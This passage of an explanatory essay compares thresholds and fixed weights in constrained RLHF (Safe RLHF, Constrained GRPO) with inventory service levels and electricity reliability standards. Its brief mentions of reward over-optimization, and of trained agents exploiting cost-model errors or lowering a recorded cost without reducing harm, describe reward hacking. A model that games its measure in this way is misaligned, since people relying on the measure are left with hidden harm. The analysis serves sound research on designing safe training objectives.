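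This doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale in Safe RLHF. On a set of test prompts, crowdworkers labelled 53.08 per cent of the original model's replies as harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's. Those percentages are easy to understand, but Dai and colleagues measured them after training. A designer who wanted at most 2 per cent of replies to be harmful would have had to guess which average score would achieve that.

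Dai and colleagues also tried subtracting the cost with a fixed weight. They tested weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and used GPT-4, another language model, to compare the resulting models with the original. The two smallest weights sacrificed harmlessness and the three largest sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

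This comparison is fairer than most in the section on training runs because it measured helpfulness and harmlessness instead of closeness to a threshold. It is still incomplete, because nobody tried a weight between 2 and 5 or varied the threshold to see how much the result depended on it. Safe RLHF also used fixed weights of its own. One, set to 0.1 in every round, penalised the model for drifting from its starting behaviour. Another, meant to help the model remember its earlier training examples, fell from 8 to 2 to 1 across rounds.

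The method needs the cost model's zero point, which is set by the safety labels. Without those labels, training has no boundary to compare the average cost with, and so no basis for raising or lowering the multiplier. Dai and colleagues note that the method then reduces to a fixed weight.

### Thresholds that took ten runs to find

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used thresholds for a different purpose in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. A reward model only approximates what people want, so past a certain score, a language model's replies can get worse, for example by becoming wordy, even as its reward keeps rising. Moskovitz and colleagues call this score the proxy point and use thresholds to stop training from pushing the reward past it.

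They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a human reply. The other was 1 if the reply had the same intent as the human one, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. They evaluated the replies with an average of six automatic measures of text quality and variety instead of human judges.

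To find the proxy points, the researchers trained ten models, each on only one of the two rewards, and tracked the quality score throughout. They fitted a surface to the results and used its highest point to set thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. For a fair comparison, they also allowed ten runs to choose the fixed weights for the ordinary method. The best constrained method produced higher-quality text than the ordinary method, but finding its thresholds took as many runs as finding the weights.

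The intent threshold is easy to read, since 0.48 means that 48 per cent of replies have the same intent as the human's. But nobody could have worked out the right value from that meaning. The threshold marks where a measurement stops being useful, and Moskovitz and colleagues had to find it by experiment. They had to be fairly precise, because thresholds 10 per cent higher or lower gave worse results.

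Thresholds did have an advantage when training lasted longer. Moskovitz and colleagues tuned both methods for runs of 128,000 steps, and when they then trained for three times as long, the constrained method was more stable than the fixed weights. With a fixed weight, training keeps raising the score, so the final score depends on how long training lasts, whereas a threshold sets the level at which training stops raising it.

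They also tried adjusting the thresholds during a single run of 256,000 steps, based on occasional checks of the quality score. This worked well and avoided most of the search. However, they caution that only a small range of threshold pairs was achievable, so the search had a moderate chance of starting near a good pair.

### What followed

Several later projects kept the learned score but changed how they enforce the limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that handle images as well as text, and still adjusts the multiplier using the cost model's average score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of meeting its constraint, and proposes a method that meets it with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language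 model unchanged and trades off reward against cost as the model generates text. These methods may help a designer enforce a limit on a learned score, but not choose the limit.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method of Moskovitz and colleagues to a learned reward model. It repeats the search for a proxy point several times and uses the most cautious result. This makes sense when the right threshold is uncertain, but the threshold is then a raw score that takes several training runs to find.

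Fixed weights are also still in use. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on updating a model's facts through its prompt, derives its reward from a constrained problem but sets the two penalty weights by hand. It states that it doesn't solve the constrained problem.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) returns to the indicator costs that Girgis and Roy used for the video game characters described earlier. People can therefore read the threshold as the share of replies or drives that may break a rule.

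| Work | What the threshold applies to | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Average learned cost: 0, then −3 | Only the zero point |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | METEOR score of 0.23 and intent match of 0.48 | Intent yes, METEOR no |
| *Safe RLHF-V* | Average learned cost | No, it is a raw score |
| *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* | Learned reward | No, it is a raw score |
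| *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* | Learned rewards | No, they are raw scores |
| Girgis and colleagues | Share of rule violations, such as 0.01 | Yes |

### Readable limits in Constrained GRPO

Girgis and colleagues built on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular way to train language models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.

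Training with a reward and a cost can combine the two before or after normalising them. Girgis and colleagues show that combining them first makes the effect of changing a multiplier hard to predict, because every change also alters the spread of the combined score. They recommend normalising the reward and each cost separately, then combining them. In a simple grid world with a limit of 1 per cent on each of two violations, normalising first let the violations rise towards the limit, while combining first held them near zero even with small multipliers.

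Normalising rewards and costs separately makes it harder to tell from a weight how many points of reward a violation offsets, as it did with the delivery robot's earnings. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 1.5 points in each of two groups of ten answers. One answer breaks the rule in the first group and five do in the second, so the costs have standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.5. With equal weights, a violation counts as much as 5 points of reward in the first group and 3 in the second. Combining rewards and costs before normalising avoids this, so a designer who knows how many points a violation should offset should prefer that order, even though the evidence from Girgis and colleagues favours normalising first for enforcing a threshold.

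They also trained a model that reads images and text to plan routes for a car. They limited each of three kinds of violation to at most 1 per cent of scenes. The table shows how often the trained models broke each rule in a set of challenging test scenes and how much progress they made along the route.

| Method | At-fault collision (%) | Left the drivable area (%) | Wrong direction (%) | Progress (0 to 1) |
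|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7 | 21.1 | 2.2 | 0.84 |
| Tuned fixed weights, normalised separately | 6.8 | 23.5 | 2.9 | 0.89 |
| Older Lagrangian method (PPO) | 1.4 | 10.9 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 4.5 | 11.3 | 1.3 | 0.87 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised separately | 4.3 | 7.2 | 1.1 | 0.80 |

The constrained methods were safer than those with fixed weights, but none met all three limits. The recommended version's rate of leaving the drivable area was 7.2 per cent, about seven times its 1 per cent threshold. The size of that miss is easy to see, but most people would be unsure how bad the miss was if a model had an average cost of −2 against a limit of −3.

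A threshold may be easy to read and still differ from what its designer wants. Girgis and colleagues set a threshold of crashes in 1 per cent of scenes because it was close to zero and still let training distinguish better drives from worse ones, not because they had decided that this crash rate was acceptable. The benchmark's own score falls to zero after any serious violation, but a model trained directly on that score learned poorly.

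### Response length, where both numbers are readable

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Longer replies cost more to produce and take longer to read, so developers often want to limit their length. They can measure length without a cost model, and people can look at a 300-token reply and decide whether it is too long.

Girgis and colleagues trained models on grade-school mathematics problems, with short answers as the main objective and constraints on correctness and format. They explain that the thresholds were meant to keep the model from giving up correctness for shorter answers, and did not imply that correctness beyond the threshold was worthless. The table gives the results for their largest models. GDPO is a method for balancing several goals without constraints.

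| Method | Average length (tokens) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 120 | 73.1 |
| GDPO | 127 | 76.8 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised separately | 257 | 88.7 |
| Older Lagrangian method (PPO) | 328 | 89.1 |

None of these methods had a target length, so the averages are only what each one happened to produce. A designer could still use the table to choose either a limit on average length or a penalty weight for it. If the average answer must be no longer than 300 tokens, the 257-token model is the most accurate of the three that qualify.

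Suppose that generating a million tokens costs $10. Moving from the 127-token model to the 257-token model adds about $0.0013 per answer and raises accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, so each extra correct answer costs about 1 cent. Moving from there to the 328-token model costs about 18 cents per extra correct answer, though that gain in accuracy could be chance. A designer who values a correct answer at 5 cents should choose the 257-token model. The penalty on length is as easy to interpret as the limit, because tokens have a price and correct answers are easy to count.

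A limit can also apply to each reply instead of the average across replies. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward of 1 for replies that pass separate checks on format, length and novelty, and 0 for replies that fail any of them. The designers don't have to weigh length against novelty, but they do have to decide what counts as passing each check.

This kind of reward gives a reply that is one token too long the same score as one that is ten times too long. The KuaiRP models also train with GRPO, which learns from differences in reward between replies in a group. If every reply in a group is too long, all of them score 0, whereas a penalty for each extra token would still favour the shortest. The limit may be easier to state, but the penalty gives the model more to learn from when it starts far from the limit.

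### Turning a learned score into a count

A threshold is easy to understand when the cost counts something people can recognise, such as a wrong answer, a reply over 300 tokens or a reply that reviewers would call harmful. A designer could turn Safe RLHF's learned cost into such a count by assigning 1 to every reply that scores above zero and 0 to the rest. The threshold would then be the maximum share of replies that the cost model may classify as harmful, and very safe replies could no longer offset dangerous ones.

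The conversion would discard information that helps training. Dai and colleagues found that harmlessness improved much less when the cost was a safety classifier's raw output, without the harmlessness rankings. A designer could keep this information by training on the detailed score and adjusting the multiplier according to the count.

The count of flagged replies would also include the cost model's mistakes. In the last two rounds, Dai and colleagues' cost models classified about 85 per cent of test replies correctly. Suppose a cost model wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless replies and misses 20 per cent of harmful ones. If 2 per cent of replies are harmful, it flags 6.5 per cent of all replies. If none are harmful, it still flags 5 per cent, so no language model could reliably meet a limit of 2 per cent without learning to exploit the cost model's errors. To correct the count, the designer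 would need people to check a sample of replies.

A rate of harmful replies is also meaningful only for a stated set of prompts. Dai and colleagues' test prompts included many designed or collected to provoke harmful replies, so the 2.45 per cent rate is weak evidence of how often the model would cause harm in ordinary conversations. They also added harder prompts to the training mix after the first round, which changes what the model must do to achieve an average cost of −3. The delivery firm has the same problem if it tests its robot only on crowded streets, but it can describe those streets to a regulator. A developer who promises that at most 2 per cent of replies will be harmful should likewise describe who will use the model and what they will ask about.

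## How inventory managers and electricity regulators choose between limits and prices

Developers have been putting limits and weights on language models for only a few years, but shops and power companies have used both for decades. A shop can limit how often it runs out of an item, or put a price on running out. An electricity regulator can limit the amount of time that supply falls short, or put a price on each unit of electricity that customers don't receive.

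### Why managers use service levels

Inventory managers call the limit a service level. In its simplest form, it is the share of weeks in which a shop doesn't run out of stock. The price is a shortage cost, which the shop counts for each unit a customer wanted that it didn't have. The shop then stocks the quantity that minimizes the total of shortage costs and holding costs, such as storage.

Georgia Tech's textbook chapter *Inventory Systems* calls the shortage cost the hardest to estimate of the three main inventory costs, the other two being ordering and holding stock. Some of it, such as emergency deliveries, is easy to count, but it also includes lost goodwill and lost sales of other items in the same order. A target service level is easier to define than a shortage cost, so practitioners tend to use one, according to Babiloni and Guijarro's *Fill rate from its definition to its calculation*.

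Liberopoulos, Tsikis and Delikouras (2010), in *Backorder penalty cost coefficient "b"*, point out that a classic model of customers waiting for late orders relies on an assumed shortage cost, meant to represent future loss of goodwill. They describe a 1966 proposal by Schwartz to drop this penalty and model the loss of future demand directly. A shop could then check its sales records to see whether customers who had to wait ordered less afterwards.

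These are researchers' accounts of what managers do, which are weaker evidence than a survey of managers. According to them, managers prefer limits partly because shortage costs are hard to estimate. A manager who can't estimate a shortage cost may settle on 95 per cent without any particular reason to think it is right.

### The price inside a service level

A manager who sets a service level also implies a shortage cost. Suppose it costs h dollars to hold one unit for a week and b dollars to be one unit short. If F is the share of weeks without a shortage, the last unit on the shelf goes unsold in a share F of weeks and costs the shop h each time. In the other weeks it prevents a shortage and saves b. The shop should add stock until the two balance:

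hF = b(1 − F), which gives F = b/(b + h).

The table shows what this implies when h is $1.

| Weeks without a shortage (%) | Implied cost of being one unit short |
|---|---|
| 90 | $9 |
| 95 | $19 |
| 98 | $49 |
| 99 | $99 |
| 99.9 | $999 |

Going from 95 to 99 per cent raises the implied price more than fivefold, but it looks like a small improvement, partly because of how the limit is worded. A manager who thinks of it as going from five bad weeks in a hundred to one can see that the limit has become five times as strict. Similarly, Roy and colleagues require an agent to stay off forbidden terrain 99 per cent of the time, and lowering that to 98 per cent would let it spend twice as much time there.

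The ratio also appears when demand is perfectly predictable. Bilkent University's course notes *Correction for Slide 15* (2020) give the best share of each order to leave for waiting customers as h/(b + h), or 5 per cent when b is 19 times h. In *On the relationship between cost and service models for general inventory systems* (2000), Van Houtum and Zijm matched several kinds of shortage cost to equivalent kinds of service level, including for systems with more than one stage. A manager can therefore set a service level and use known solutions to the cost problem to find the right stock. Van Houtum and Zijm consider service levels more appropriate in practice than shortage costs.

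A rough estimate of the shortage cost may be good enough. Suppose weekly demand follows a bell curve with an average of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. If being one unit short costs $49, the shop should stock 141 units. A manager who wrongly puts the cost at $99, about twice the true value, will stock 147, and the shop's average weekly cost will rise by about 3 per cent, from about $48 to $50. A larger error matters more. If the true cost is $99 and the manager uses $19, the shop stocks 133 units and its weekly cost is 40 per cent higher than necessary.

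A service level can also be ambiguous. Managers measure service in several ways, so two who agree on "95 per cent service" could want very different amounts of stock. One measure is the fill rate, the share of demand that the shop meets immediately from its shelves. Babiloni and Guijarro warn that people sometimes overlook the technical details behind its simple definition. With 133 units in stock, the shop avoids a shortage in 95 per cent of weeks and supplies 99.6 per cent of the units customers ask for. With 107, it supplies 95 per cent of the units but runs out in more than a third of weeks.

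### How one day in ten years became a standard

Electricity planners can't build enough power stations to rule out every shortage, so they must decide how much shortage to accept. They usually set a limit on loss-of-load expectation, the time per year that they expect supply to fall short of demand. European countries measure it in hours, while much of North America counts the days with any shortage, whether it lasts one hour or 24.

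The usual North American limit is one day in ten years. Stenclik (2024), in *New Resource Adequacy Criteria for the Energy Transition*, calls its exact origins "nebulous". Billinton and Chu, in *Early History on the Application of Probability Methods*, searched the early engineering papers and concluded that C. W. Watchorn was probably the first to propose it.

In 1947, Watchorn and a co-author gave an acceptable range of one day in 27 years to one day in 88 years, and implied that one day in 8.66 years might be undesirable. By 1950, Watchorn was recommending one day in eight to ten years and using 8.66 years as an example. In 1951 he wrote that one day in ten years "is believed" to be reasonable and adequate. Billinton and Chu found no justification for the figure in any of these papers, although Watchorn cited his own earlier work as if it contained one. His method may explain part of the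 change, because his later figures allowed for demand forecasting errors, which raise the calculated risk of a shortage.

Other engineers proposed different limits. In 1950, Giuseppe Calabrese suggested one day in about 50 years, counting only shortages that remained after the operator had lowered the voltage to reduce demand. Stenclik notes that this roughly equaled one day in 5.6 years without the voltage reduction. Calabrese also wanted planners to consider local conditions. But from about 1960, nearly all the papers that Billinton and Chu reviewed used one day in ten years. Watchorn himself called it a tradition that planners might want to break if they could save enough money.

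Planners mostly kept to the traditional standard. NRRI's *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning* (2011) describes decades of reliance on it, and Stenclik quotes the paper's observation that customers rarely complained about the resulting reliability. But customers who rarely lose power have little reason to complain, even if they are paying for more power stations than they need.

Experience is also a poor guide to whether a system meets a limit on such rare events. If shortages occur independently at the permitted rate, there is a 37 per cent chance of having none in ten years. At twice that rate, the chance is still 14 per cent. Planners therefore check the limit with simulations, and the results depend on their assumptions. An article on Energy Central gives the example of the extra power that some generators can produce in an emergency. Leaving it out of the simulation makes the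 standard harder to meet. An inspector can count a delivery robot's collisions, but would likewise need a simulation to check a limit on very rare accidents.

### What a count of bad days leaves out

Stenclik's main objections are that planners treat the limit as "an arbitrary line in the sand", often without weighing cost against reliability, and that it ignores the size and length of a shortage. His report shows how a battery that can cover only part of a shortage can change the count. In all three cases below, customers go without 14 megawatt-hours of electricity. (A megawatt-hour is 1,000 kilowatt-hours, the units on a household bill.)

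| How the operator uses the battery | Hours of shortage | Largest shortage (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as the shortage starts | 5 | 4 |
| To shorten the shortage | 4 | 4 |
| To keep the shortage shallow | 8 | 2 |

A limit on hours favours the second schedule and makes the third look twice as bad, while a fixed price per megawatt-hour treats all three the same. Stenclik points out that damage grows disproportionately as shortages get larger and longer, so both methods may misstate the actual damage. He recommends adding a limit on the total energy that customers go without, along with some measure of extreme events. Indicator costs also misstate damage when they count a brushed sleeve and a broken leg as one contact each.

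### A limit calculated from a price

Great Britain's limit is three hours a year and, unlike the North American one, is backed by a calculation. The UK government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013) starts from the value of lost load, the cost to customers of going without one megawatt-hour, which the government put at £16,950. The government also estimated that one more megawatt of peaking plant, which runs mainly when demand is highest, would cost £47,180 a year.

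In every hour of shortage, that extra megawatt would supply one megawatt-hour that customers would otherwise have gone without. It is therefore worth building as long as the expected hours of shortage are above

£47,180 ÷ £16,950 = 2.78 hours a year.

Below that, customers would pay more for the plant than avoiding the shortages was worth to them. The government rounded the result to three hours. The same reasoning applies to the last unit on the shop's shelf.

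The same arithmetic gives the price that a conventional limit implies. If a day of shortage in North America typically includes three hours without enough power, a limit of one day in ten years allows 0.3 hours a year. At the British cost of plant, that limit would make sense only if a lost megawatt-hour were worth about £157,000, more than nine times the British figure. The three hours are an assumption, and American plant may cost more or less. Still, a planner who defends the limit ought to be able to say why the implied price is reasonable.

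The British calculation supports a limit of about three hours, but low and high estimates of its two inputs give answers from 0.9 to 6.4 hours. At the time, France had a limit of three hours, the Netherlands four and Ireland eight. Britain's estimates could justify the French or Dutch limit, but not the Irish one.

Much of that range comes from the price. *The Value of Lost Load (VoLL) for Electricity in Great Britain* (London Economics, 2013) estimated it with a survey that asked people to choose between hypothetical power cuts and payments. The estimates were £10,290 for households and £35,490 for small and medium-sized businesses, and the government used a weighted average. People wanted more money to accept a power cut than they would pay to avoid one. The government used the higher figures, on the grounds that people already regard a reliable supply as theirs. The lower figures would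 have justified more hours of shortage.

The calculation also appears to use two different definitions of a shortage. For the three-hour limit, British law counts a shortage from the moment the grid operator has to take emergency measures, including ones customers may not notice, such as lowering the voltage. The price appears to be based on the cost of cutting customers off. If the average shortage did half as much harm per megawatt-hour as a disconnection, the same formula would give 5.6 hours. The advisers who raised this problem in the *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026), published by Britain's energy department (DESNZ), want the government to review the legal definition.

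Other places are also bringing prices into the decision. Stenclik describes European Union rules from 2019 that let each member state set its own limit based on costs and benefits. In Texas, the grid operator recommended valuing lost load at about $35,000 per megawatt-hour for planning and for its reliability standard, using a survey in Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024).

### Keeping the limit and changing the practice

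A limit with a calculation behind it can also become a convention if nobody repeats the calculation. By 2026, both inputs to the British calculation were more than ten years old. CMS's *Capacity Market reset* reports that the government kept the three-hour limit in July 2026 for its next auctions of generating capacity.

The price, at least, seems to have changed little in real terms. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* repeated the survey and estimated £23,271 per megawatt-hour, compared with £23,575 for the older estimate in 2025 prices. The formula would still give about 2.8 hours if the cost of plant had also risen only with inflation, but 4.3 hours if plant now cost £100,000 per megawatt a year.

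But NERA found that the price per megawatt-hour had stayed about the same because two changes offset each other. People wanted less compensation for a short power cut than before, but they also used less electricity. People also minded power cuts more in winter, but they used more electricity then, so the winter price per megawatt-hour was lower than the summer price. A planner who relied on these prices alone would work harder to prevent summer power cuts, even though people minded winter ones more.

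Britain has also been buying more capacity than the three-hour limit requires. The grid operator considers many possible futures and works out the cost of buying too much or too little capacity in each. It then recommends the amount with the smallest worst-case cost. The energy department's advisers say this has led to fewer than three expected hours of shortage in the central forecast. In 2025 and 2026 the operator also added a safety margin to its recommendations. In 2026 the margin was 0.4 of the 5.0 gigawatts it recommended buying for the winter of 2027 and the months around it.

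The advisers point out that a blackout would damage the operator's reputation but that it pays nothing for unnecessary capacity, although they found no evidence that it had substantially exploited its position. Ministers have broadly accepted the operator's recommendations. The advisers think the official limit may need to change to match the caution the government has shown in practice. This complicates Ramirez and colleagues' argument that changes to a threshold are visible, because the practical requirement became stricter while the published number stayed at three, and it took a technical report to explain the difference.

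Extra caution can be sensible when the price is uncertain. Billinton and Chu describe how a study for Ontario Hydro, a Canadian power company, used customer surveys to estimate the cost of shortages. The total cost of power stations and shortages changed little over a range of reliability levels, but rose faster with too little capacity than with too much. The planners therefore chose a point towards the more reliable end of that range. The surveys showed which kind of mistake would be more expensive, but not exactly where to set the limit.

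### Why this is harder for a trained agent

British planners could calculate their limit because they knew roughly what a power station cost and how much electricity it would supply in a shortage. A shop can likewise use past sales to estimate how often it would need one more unit of stock. But the delivery robot's operator has to train the robot first to find out how much performance it loses by avoiding one more collision.

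Trained agents are also more likely to exploit a badly chosen measure. Adding stock or power stations reduces shortages under any sensible definition, but an agent searches through many kinds of behaviour for whatever scores best. It may find one that lowers the recorded cost without reducing the harm, much as a battery schedule can shorten a shortage without supplying more electricity.

An operator who knows the price of a collision could still use it to justify a limit. At $2,000 per collision, training leads to policy C, so the operator could publish a limit of five collisions per 1,000 hours. The city could check the limit against the robot's logs, and critics could dispute the $2,000. If delivery fees later doubled, the same price would justify a limit of ten, and the operator would have to decide whether to change the published limit.
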